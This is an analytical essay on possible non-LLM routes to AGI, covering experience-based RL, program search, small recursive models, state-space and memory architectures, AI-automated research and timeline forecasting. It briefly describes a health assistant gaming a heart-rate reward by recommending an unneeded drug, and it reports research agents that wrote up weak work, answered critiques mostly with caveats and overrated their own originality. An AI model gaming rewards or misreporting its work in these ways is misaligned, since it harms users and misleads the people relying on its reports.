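David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think human data is the main limit on AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that imitates people will have trouble going far beyond them. They want agents that act over months or years and learn continually from the results.

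AlphaZero (2017) is their best precedent. It learned chess without studying a single human game:

1. A neural network looked at a position and gave two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.
2. A search program used these outputs to explore promising lines of play, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess.
3. The program played both sides of a game this way until it ended.
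4. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to the search's choices and its estimates were closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle started again.

After nine hours of training and about 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero was better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

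Chess made this easy because the rules give an exact score at the end and a computer can simulate a game almost instantly. If each of those 44 million games had taken an hour, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years. An agent learning to run a company can't speed up its customers, and it may not find out for years whether a decision was good.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, helps with delayed results. The agent updates each prediction towards a later, better-informed one:

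V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value the agent expects from situation s, r is any reward it has just received, and s′ is the next situation. The step size α controls how fast the agent learns, and γ controls how much distant rewards count. Suppose an agent gives a project a 60% chance of success and, after a good week, gives it 70%. If there has been no reward yet, α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the agent raises its estimate for the earlier situation to 61%, so it learns before the project ends. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

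But the agent still needs a reward that reflects what people want. Silver and Sutton suggest using real-world measurements, such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels, with user feedback to decide which ones matter. An assistant meant to improve someone's health might be rewarded for lowering their resting heart rate. It could do this by recommending exercise, but also by recommending a drug they don't need. User feedback might catch that mistake, but it would also bring back some of the human judgment that Silver and Sutton want to rely on less.

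In mathematics, a proof checker solves the reward problem. Silver and Sutton cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Developers now train reasoning models with a similar combination of human data and practice, so AlphaProof is degree 2. An agent that learned everything from its own experience, with no human text, would be degree 4. No such agent has yet acquired anything like an LLM's range of knowledge.

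### Searching for programs

Another way to learn from little data is symbolic AI, in which a system searches for a short program that explains the examples it has. If it finds one that explains three examples, it can apply the same program to a fourth. People can also read and check the program.

The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 50 basic operations, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, programs that are ten operations long. A computer that tests a million a second would need about 3,100 years to test them all. If a neural network narrows the choice to five likely operations at each step, only 9.8 million programs remain, and the search takes ten seconds. But the network can also rule out the right operation. If it includes the right one 95% of the time at each step, the search includes the correct program only 60% of the time.

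Chollet favours this kind of guided search and co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to pursue it. DreamCoder, an earlier system, also made its search easier over time. When it found useful pieces of code in several solutions, it added them to its library as single operations. *Shots on Goal*, fchaubard's undated personal list of twelve possible routes to AGI, lists the number of combinations and the difficulty of turning raw sights and sounds into symbols among the main obstacles to this approach.

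Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) shows how a neural network and a symbolic program can work together. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Suppose triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

1. The symbolic engine applies its rules to the given facts and lists everything that follows. The equality of the two angles isn't on the list.
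2. A language model, trained on 100 million proofs that a computer had generated, suggests adding a point to the diagram. Here it suggests D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. It now knows that AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and both smaller triangles share the side AD.
4. The two smaller triangles therefore have the same shape and size, so the angles at B and C are equal and the proof is complete. If the engine had failed, the language model would have suggested another point.

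AlphaGeometry combined a language model, which supplied ideas, with a symbolic engine, which made sure that every step was valid. It solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 14 for the engine alone, but it could only do geometry. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on the whole Olympiad, including its geometry problem, from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Those models didn't need a symbolic engine, which weakens the case that hybrid systems are necessary for this kind of reasoning.

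#### Are coding agents already hybrids?

Language models now write programs, run them and use the results. Marcus counts this as neural-symbolic AI, since an ordinary programming language is a symbolic system. Supporters of scaling can answer that the model learned to write code the same way it learned to write French, and that using a tool doesn't make it a different kind of system.

Coding agents and GPT-6 Astra's notes and programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games both support Marcus's view that symbols help, but neither supports the view that AGI needs a new learning method. AlphaGeometry is closer to a true hybrid because its builders wrote the symbolic engine and had it perform every deduction, whereas a coding agent chooses when to use a program.

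Others use the same products to support a third view. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name Codex and Claude Code as early examples of "agentic AI", in which coordinated specialists divide up a task. They argue that such a team learns more efficiently than one large model. In their simplest case, the team's error divided by the single model's error is about:

K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

K is the number of specialists and N is the number of training examples. D measures how many ways the inputs can vary across all the tasks together, and d measures this for the most complicated single task. If D is 20, d is 5 and there are ten specialists, the team's error is 26% higher than the single model's with a million examples but 55% lower with a billion. The advantage also depends on sending each task to the right specialist, and on the single model not learning the same division of labour internally.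 Large models may well learn it, so this is a weak argument against them.

Chang wants a control layer above the LLM and cites evidence that one is still needed despite more reasoning training. In his tests, GPT-5.1 gave in to a user's wrong suggestion 11.4% of the time, more often than less capable models in the same line. After seeing two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, every leading LLM he tested answered 11 to "8 − 3". He takes this to show that the model already contains the patterns it needs and that the context determines which ones it uses. A team of agents would be degree 3, like Chang's control layer, though a simple version of either is hard to distinguish from a good harness.

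### Tiny networks that revise their answers

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has only 27 million parameters, and the team trained it on about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle, with no pretraining on text. One part of the network updates quickly to work on details, while another updates slowly to guide it. The model produces a complete answer, then feeds its internal state back in to improve the answer, up to 16 times.

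In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one network with two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, and updates them in turn. These are the scores that each team reported:

| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard sudoku | 55% | 87% |
| Finding the shortest path through a large maze | 75% | 85% |
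| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |

TRM did well on sudokus and mazes on which several leading LLMs of early 2025 scored zero, even though it had less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters as the language model Chinchilla.

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where it scored 32%, and then changed one part at a time to find out what had produced the score. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Repeated revision mattered much more, with the first revision alone raising the score by 13 points. Training on other puzzles helped less than expected. The model scored 41% on the 400 puzzles in the test after full training, and still scored 31% when trained only on the example grids from those puzzles.

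So the hierarchy that HRM is named for contributed little. The model was mostly learning each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples, so it has to train again before it can attempt a new one. It also can't answer a question about history or write a letter. But it can learn from a few examples with so little computing power, which critics say LLMs can't do, and TRM's results suggest that HRM's weren't a fluke.

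These models are at degree 4 because they learn differently from an LLM, even though they're built from familiar parts. LLMs have also gained the useful component, repeated revision, in a different way. A reasoning model revises its work in writing, and the refinement loops in the 2025 ARC Prize contest revised programs.

### New kinds of memory

For a text of a million tokens, a transformer makes about 500 billion comparisons in every layer that uses full attention. State-space models avoid this by updating their running summary, which has a fixed size, once per token. In the simplest version:

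h_t = A × h_(t−1) + B × x_t

Here x_t is the new token, h is the summary, A controls how much of the old summary remains, and B controls how much of the new token is added to it. If A is 0.9, only 0.003% of a token's contribution is left after 100 more tokens. If A is 0.999, 90% is left, but unimportant words remain too. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, adjusts these values for each token, so the model can learn to keep a name and discard a filler word.

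A Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on language tests, but its fixed-size summary can't hold everything. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models had trouble looking up a number in a long phone book in the prompt. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat a normal transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. Nvidia, IBM and Alibaba have since released models that combine attention with designs like Mamba's.

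State-space models still predict the next token, and their main benefit is that they need less computation to process long texts. A pure state-space model might count as degree 4 because of its architecture, while the hybrids are degree 3 at most. Neither type has shown a kind of ability that transformers lack.

Networks that change their weights in use are more relevant to the critics' main complaint. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024), Google researchers gave a language model a small extra network as its memory. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory M predicts v from k. The error, ‖M(k) − v‖², measures how surprising the text is, and the memory's weights change to reduce it.

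Suppose the memory is a single weight that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 10. The slope of the error is 2 × (0 − 10) = −20. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight rises by 5. If the same pair appears again, the slope is only −10 and the weight rises by 2.5, to 7.5. Surprising information therefore changes the memory most. A separate setting makes old contents fade, so the memory doesn't fill up.

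Titans could find specific facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens. But its memory covers one long text at a time, and the main network's weights stay fixed. The experiments didn't test whether it could learn a job over a year without losing old skills. Titans is a good example of degree 3, and a version that kept learning for years would be closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

### Who is paying for these ideas?

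World models have attracted the most visible funding:

| Company | Led by | Funding round |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun (executive chairman) and Alexandre LeBrun (chief executive) | $1.03 billion, March 2026 |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion, February 2026 |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | $310 million, June 2026 |
| General Intuition | Pim de Witte | $134 million, October 2025 |
| SpAItial | Matthias Niessner | $13 million |

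The figures for AMI and SpAItial come from Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and those for World Labs and General Intuition come from Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (Dotson, 2026) covers the Odyssey round.

AMI's investors valued it at $3.5 billion, excluding the money they put in, although LeBrun says the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months. It plans to work first with factories and hospitals. LeBrun also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. If he was right, the total invested in "world models" will overstate how much research is being done on alternatives to LLMs.

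Companies are also pursuing other approaches. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which is working on AI that learns from experience. Liquid AI, which designs alternatives to the standard transformer, raised $250 million in December 2024. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without explaining its method.

Secret research makes degrees 4 and 5 harder to tell apart. If Safe Superintelligence has a secret new method, forecasters know no more about it than if nobody had formulated it. In the 2012–13 poll, such a method would have belonged to the category of unlisted methods that at least one researcher knew.

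### Do small results survive at scale?

The usual objection to these proposals is that small experiments often mislead. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in the same setup. Most didn't meaningfully improve performance, even though their inventors had reported gains. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at several sizes and found that the best one at a small size often wasn't the best at a larger one.

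An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a transformer's avoidable error halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as Chinchilla's roughly does. A rival starts with 20% less error, but its error falls by only 45% each time:

| Increase in compute | Transformer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100 times | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 times | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.125 | 0.133 |

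The rival design is ahead in every experiment a university could afford, but loses at the largest scale. The reverse can also happen, so small experiments may have led researchers to abandon designs that would have won at large scale.

Good ideas that survive often end up inside transformers. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA-style world model to a vision-language-action model. When π0 and π0.5 missed an object, they didn't try to grasp it again, because their training data contained no second attempts. VLA-JEPA did try again, apparently because it had also learned from videos of people. It picked up a banana in about 50% of ten trials, no better than π0.5. The Mamba hybrids are a stronger example, since they kept most of Mamba's efficiency and used a little attention to fix its main weakness. If most gains in efficiency come from small changes, as Genewein and colleagues think, the field can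 take the useful part of a rival approach without adopting the rest.

Supporters of the alternatives answer that nobody has given them a fair test. The figures below are training compute, estimated where necessary as six times the parameters times the tokens:

| Model | Operations |
|---|---|
| Largest Titans model, 2024 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Largest RoboJEPA model, 2026 | 9.5 × 10²² |
| Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Mamba hybrid, 2024 | 1.7 × 10²³ |
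| Chinchilla, 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The largest JEPA predictor so far was trained with about a sixth of the compute used for Chinchilla and a two-hundredth of that used for GPT-4, not counting the earlier training of its encoder. The five world-model companies' funding rounds total about $2.5 billion, or 0.3% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

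The case that more compute would help is stronger for some approaches than for others. RoboJEPA's error was already close to its floor, so a hundred times more compute without better data probably wouldn't help it much. Mamba has been tested at a useful size, and hybrids did best. Titans and the tiny recursive models, HRM and TRM, have had the least compute and may gain the most from more. Nobody knows whether they would, because HRM and TRM trained on so few examples that it isn't obvious what data a much larger version should be trained on.

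### Proposals with missing parts

Some alternatives are only partly worked out. LeCun's 2022 design includes a "configurator", which sets up the other modules for each task, but he left open how it would learn to break a complicated goal into smaller ones. OaK, Sutton's plan for an agent that learns entirely from experience, requires a neural network that can keep learning indefinitely without losing its abilities, and he says reliable methods for this don't exist yet. If either design led to AGI after somebody invented the missing part, it would be debatable whether the method was already known in 2026.

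Other proposals exist mainly as mathematics. fchaubard's list includes the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change will help, and AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. Finding such proofs takes an enormous amount of computation, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. Both proposals define what a very intelligent machine would do, but not how to do it with a realistic amount of computation, which may be the method nobody has found yet.

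A forecaster has to decide in advance how to classify such cases. One reasonable rule is to ask whether the missing part is a new way of learning. A better camera or a larger dataset for JEPA would leave it at degree 4. But if OaK works because somebody discovers how a network can learn for decades without forgetting, that discovery belongs at degree 5, even if the finished system is still credited to Sutton.

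## Could language models find the missing method?

A language model might make the discovery that OaK needs, or find a method that nobody has formulated. On this combined route, LLMs fall short of AGI but become good enough at AI research to find the method that replaces them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something similar on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. Asked about underrated areas of AI, he bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them. He thought models were finally smart enough to help find it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI, and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how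 to build AGI.

But Altman didn't say that AGI needs the new architecture. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told students in the same talk that those in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", which implies AGI by about mid-2028. He may expect the new architecture to arrive after AGI, or to make it cheaper. His remark about the architecture shows that he thinks a very large discovery remains, which is a weaker claim than the one Marcus takes from it.

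A commenter in an online debate about LLMs made a more careful version of the argument. Training runs may reach 10²⁹ operations within a few years, about 5,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so a run of that size would come around 2029 if that rate held from GPT-4 onward. The commenter suggested that the resulting model might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, but still barely good enough to develop a better architecture within another year or two. For an unfamiliar kind of task, it could train a new version of itself on problems it had written. This would waste a lot of computing power, but it would only have to work once. The commenter didn't claim that this would probably happen, only that nobody could be confident in advance that it wouldn't.

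### How much of the research can AI do?

To find a new method, researchers have to choose a question, propose a mechanism, build it, test it in small experiments and judge whether it will work at scale. AI systems are already good at building and testing, but they are much worse at choosing questions and judging what will work at scale.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

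OpenAI has also hired a person to lead its search for architectures. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for the job in June 2026. Two years earlier, Google had paid about $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology and bring him and part of his team back. Companies evidently still highly value a few people's judgment about architectures.

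Anthropic measures automation differently. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which may be too generous to Claude. A constant bias would have raised the February figure too, so some of the increase is probably real. But the estimate is a share of all the work, so if most of that work is engineering, Claude could lead a quarter of it without choosing any research direction.

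#### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole process. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. The people who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents produced:

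| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6, reject | 1 out of 6, strong reject |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

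The agents' first hypotheses were also much like the experts' own, but the agents had trouble deciding whether a hypothesis had failed. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents then wrote up weak results with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

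Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the score for reinforcement learning, which might teach models better judgment. But they can't tell whether this reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

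Two papers are a small sample, and the experts knew that AI had written them. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Stronger models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra, may do better. Still, these questions were probably easier than finding a replacement for the transformer, because the experts had already chosen them and knew a person could make progress on them in a few months.

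### Has AI already found an architecture that works at scale?

Some systems avoid the need for judgment by trying a large number of designs and keeping those with the best scores. ASI-Arch, which researchers first described in 2025, proposes a change to a network, writes the code, trains the result and uses what it learns in later attempts. *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a search for better forms of linear attention, a cheaper substitute for the transformer's usual attention:

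| Stage | Number of designs |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 1,773 |
| Passed the first screening | 1,350 |
| Went on to the next stage | About 150 |
| Did better in tests with 340 million parameters | 105 |
| Trained with 1.3 billion parameters | 5 |

The best design beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention, by 0.97 percentage points on average. Mamba2, one of the strongest human designs, beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

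The top score among many designs is partly due to luck. If 150 designs were really no better than DeltaNet, and chance typically moved each score by 0.3 points, the luckiest would still appear about 0.8 points better. ASI-Arch's developers guarded against this by testing the five finalists on six sets of problems they hadn't used earlier, and the advantage held. The same ideas also improved three other families of design, including Mamba2.

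The gains are therefore probably real, but they are small, and so were the models tested. Chinchilla had 54 times as many parameters as the largest models in the search. The best designs mostly combined several ways of processing text and chose between them for each input. Researchers were already using such combinations, so the result is a useful variation on a known type of design.

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose changes to programs, and the system keeps those that score best on automatic tests. It has sped up training at the largest scale. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that it made one part of Gemini's computation 23% faster and cut the model's training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if that part took up about 5% of training time. The speedup did not change how Gemini learns.

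Lion is the closest a machine has come to finding a learning rule. It is an optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights after an error. Google researchers found it in 2023 with an evolutionary search over short programs, then simplified the result by hand. Lion moves every weight by the same amount at each step, and the errors determine only the direction. Google has used it in a commercial system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The search didn't depend on an LLM, so machines can find useful learning rules without anything like human understanding. But Lion trains ordinary neural networks and doesn't give them lasting memory or any other missing ability.

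Nobody has publicly reported a leading model whose architecture was designed mainly by AI. Companies keep many design details secret, so such a model could exist. If it does, it hasn't yet produced an advance that outsiders could recognize as a new approach.

### Does the discovery need original ideas?

The main objection to the combined route is that LLMs may lack the ability the discovery requires. Byrnes and others think that LLMs can use the concepts in their training data but can't build new ones, and a method that nobody has formulated isn't in that data. If LLMs can only rearrange what people knew in 2026, and no arrangement of those ideas is enough for AGI, then using more LLMs as researchers won't produce the missing method.

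Supporters of the route can reply that many discoveries rearrange existing parts, as the transformer largely did. Translation networks had used attention since 2014, alongside recurrent layers that read a sentence one word at a time. Researchers at Google removed the recurrent layers and kept the attention, along with a few other existing parts. Testing the design took little computing power, since they trained their smaller model in 12 hours on eight chips. An automated search with the same parts might have found the design.

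Whether search can replace insight depends on how many components have to change together. ASI-Arch used about 10,000 chip-hours to explore 1,773 designs, or 5.6 chip-hours per design. If the missing method required the right choice for each of five components, with 20 options for each, there would be 3.2 million combinations, and the 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4 could test them all in under four days. With ten components, the same chips would need more than 30,000 years.

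A search can avoid testing every combination by improving one component at a time, as long as each change helps by itself. Major inventions often depend on changes that help only in combination. Removing recurrence from a translation network without strengthening its attention would have made it worse, so a search that kept only improvements would have rejected this first step towards the transformer.

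The search also needs a score that rewards the abilities AGI requires. ASI-Arch selected designs that did well on standard tests after brief training. If AGI needs a network that can learn a job over a year without losing old skills, such a score would not favor a design that was good at this but slightly worse at predicting text. Someone would first have to invent a quick test for lasting learning, which could be as hard as inventing the method itself.

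Ideas that are merely new are easy to produce. A short program could print millions of mathematical definitions by combining known properties at random, and a few of them would probably be useful. A mathematician's skill lies largely in recognizing the useful ones. So even if LLMs can do without deep originality, they still need good judgment, and the agents in the two case studies were weakest at that. In each review, they scored highest or joint highest on originality, although the experts said that the work was built mostly on earlier research.

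LLMs have also produced new results in mathematics and computing. Genewein and colleagues list several, including faster ways to multiply matrices and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantages of quantum computers. These results make it hard to argue that LLMs only repeat what they have read. But people had already posed the problems, and a program could check the answers. It would be stronger evidence if scientists adopted new concepts from an LLM about as often as they do from a human researcher.

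### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A slow start might not matter if AI research is accelerating. Better models would help build still better ones, until they could do the steps they now fail at. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this process would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is:

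return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The first term, the return to research, is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. The second is how much a more capable AI adds to that effort, and the third is how much the AI's capability rises when algorithms improve. If the product of the three terms is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, but if it is below 1, the improvements get smaller.

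Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, they calculate that the product exceeds 1 if a one-point rise makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out. At that rate, a model five points better would make research about 54% more productive, but it would have to double productivity to reach the threshold.

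The product is therefore about 0.6. If it stayed constant, a 10% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. Progress would be about two and a half times as fast as without help from AI, but it would depend on companies continuing to add people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also call the calculation tentative. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve range from about 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because they cover different stages of training and sizes of model, so the threshold is uncertain too.

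Their model treats algorithms mostly as a single quantity, but they expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Suppose training has two parts that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. If that part becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. If it becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total is still $50.5 million. This kind of acceleration comes in spurts, which end when the part AI hasn't improved makes up most of the cost.

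Testing architectures takes a lot of compute, partly because small experiments can underrate them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over seven years, those rates compound to a 17-fold reduction for small models and a 610-fold reduction for the largest. A search that used only small models would miss most of the value of such improvements and might discard the best ones.

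However, the combined route needs only one successful discovery, which could come without self-sustaining acceleration, from research that was speeding up only slightly. Acceleration could also happen without producing that discovery. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other useful work. In that case, companies could have extremely efficient LLMs that still lacked whatever AGI requires.

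### Does a missing method mean a long wait?

In the combined route, progress in LLMs could bring the discovery of the missing method closer, even if LLMs never became AGI themselves. This weakens the conclusion, often drawn by people who think AGI needs a new method, that AGI is far away. That conclusion would make sense if only people could find the method, working at their usual speed.

How much closer depends on which parts of the research AI can speed up. Suppose human researchers would need another 20 years, half of it for building and testing and half for finding and choosing ideas. These numbers are invented, and so is the tenfold speed-up in the table:

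| What AI makes ten times faster | Time to find the method |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years |
| Building and testing | 11 years |
| Everything | 2 years |

In this example, whether AI can supply originality and judgment changes the wait by nine years. Automating the engineering, which AI has come closest to doing, also saves nine years, but it cannot alone bring the wait below ten. Large training runs would add some time to every row, since they take months however good the researchers are.

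The two halves of the route are not independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI needs a new method and a 50% chance that LLMs will soon be good at every part of AI research. She can't just multiply these to get a 30% chance that LLMs will quickly find the new method. If LLMs fall short of AGI because they can't form new concepts, they will probably fall short as researchers for the same reason. Her 50% might then drop to 20% in the cases where a new method is needed, making the combined route 12% likely. But if LLMs fall short only because they can't remember last week's work, a good system of notes might be enough for research, and her 50% would drop much less.

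So the reason LLMs fall short matters as much as whether they do. Someone who expects a long delay has to explain why the ability LLMs lack is also needed to find the missing method. Byrnes thinks it is needed because science depends on building new concepts. A critic who objects that LLMs can't do physical tasks such as folding laundry would need a different argument.

### Who would get the credit?

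Suppose that in 2029 a large group of LLM agents finds a new way for networks to learn, and that in 2031 a system using it becomes the first AGI. The system contains no transformer. Forecasters who had answered questions about the route to AGI would get very different results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | No |
| Will AGI need a method that nobody had formulated in 2026? | Yes |
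| Will scaling current approaches yield AGI? | Open to argument |
| Will larger LLMs help to bring about AGI? | Yes |

If a language model found the missing method, Marcus could say he was right that AGI needed a new architecture. Supporters of scaling could answer that their models found it, and that the money he considers wasted on data centres paid for the discovery. Both would have a fair case, because his claim is about how AGI works and theirs is about how it was discovered. Forecasters could avoid the dispute by asking separately what method the first AGI uses and who or what discovered it.

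The second of those questions could be hard to answer. In ASI-Arch, people chose linear attention as the subject and set up the tests, while the AI system proposed the designs. In a company, hundreds of people and thousands of agents might contribute to one result. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the 81-page technical document that OpenAI published with the models doesn't mention Sol's role in training Luna or the time saved.

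## How can anyone forecast a method that nobody has found?

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a method nobody has found has to guess when a person or a language model will find it. She can't judge how close researchers are to something she can't describe, but she can count how often discoveries of roughly that size have happened, or how many years people have tried and failed to build AGI. She can also calculate when known methods would be enough and assume that any discovery would bring AGI sooner. For the next ten years, counting discoveries gives a probability of 53% and counting failed years gives 2.6%. The figures differ partly because they are for different events.

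### The age of the last breakthrough

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI. He says the important question is then how big the missing advance is. He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If so, the missing advance would be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

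To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb named after a New York delicatessen where comedians used to meet. If an idea has lasted a certain number of years, the rule is to expect it to last about as many more. The formula comes from a simple argument. Suppose T years separate one breakthrough from the next, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the usual length of such gaps looks at a random moment, a years after the last one. The share of the gap that has already passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next breakthrough comes within t years if T is at most a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + t), so:

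P(wait at most t) = t ÷ (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally large advance within three years is therefore 3 ÷ 12, or 25%, and within nine years it is 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The 25% point always comes at a third of the idea's age, and the 75% point at three times its age. Alexander gives figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the same formula covers larger and smaller advances:

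| Last advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

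Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs another transformer or another deep learning should still give that advance a 25% chance of coming in the next three to five years. People who expect AGI from LLMs alone predict about the same timeline. This is a good argument against dismissing AGI as remote because it needs a new paradigm. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that another transformer will take more than 27 years, so it does not justify confidence that AGI is near.

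The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because far more people forecast AGI now than in 1980. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post, points out that if the number of people asking the question keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will ask it during the last doubling. If the number doubles every five years, the typical wait is five years, however old the last breakthrough is. But interest in AI also grew fast in the early 1980s, and the same reasoning would have put AGI a few years away then.

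### Objections to counting breakthroughs

Alexander lists six landmark discoveries: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning in 2024. He chose them knowing which ideas had led to LLMs. A forecaster in 1976 would have had a different list, probably including several ideas that came to nothing.

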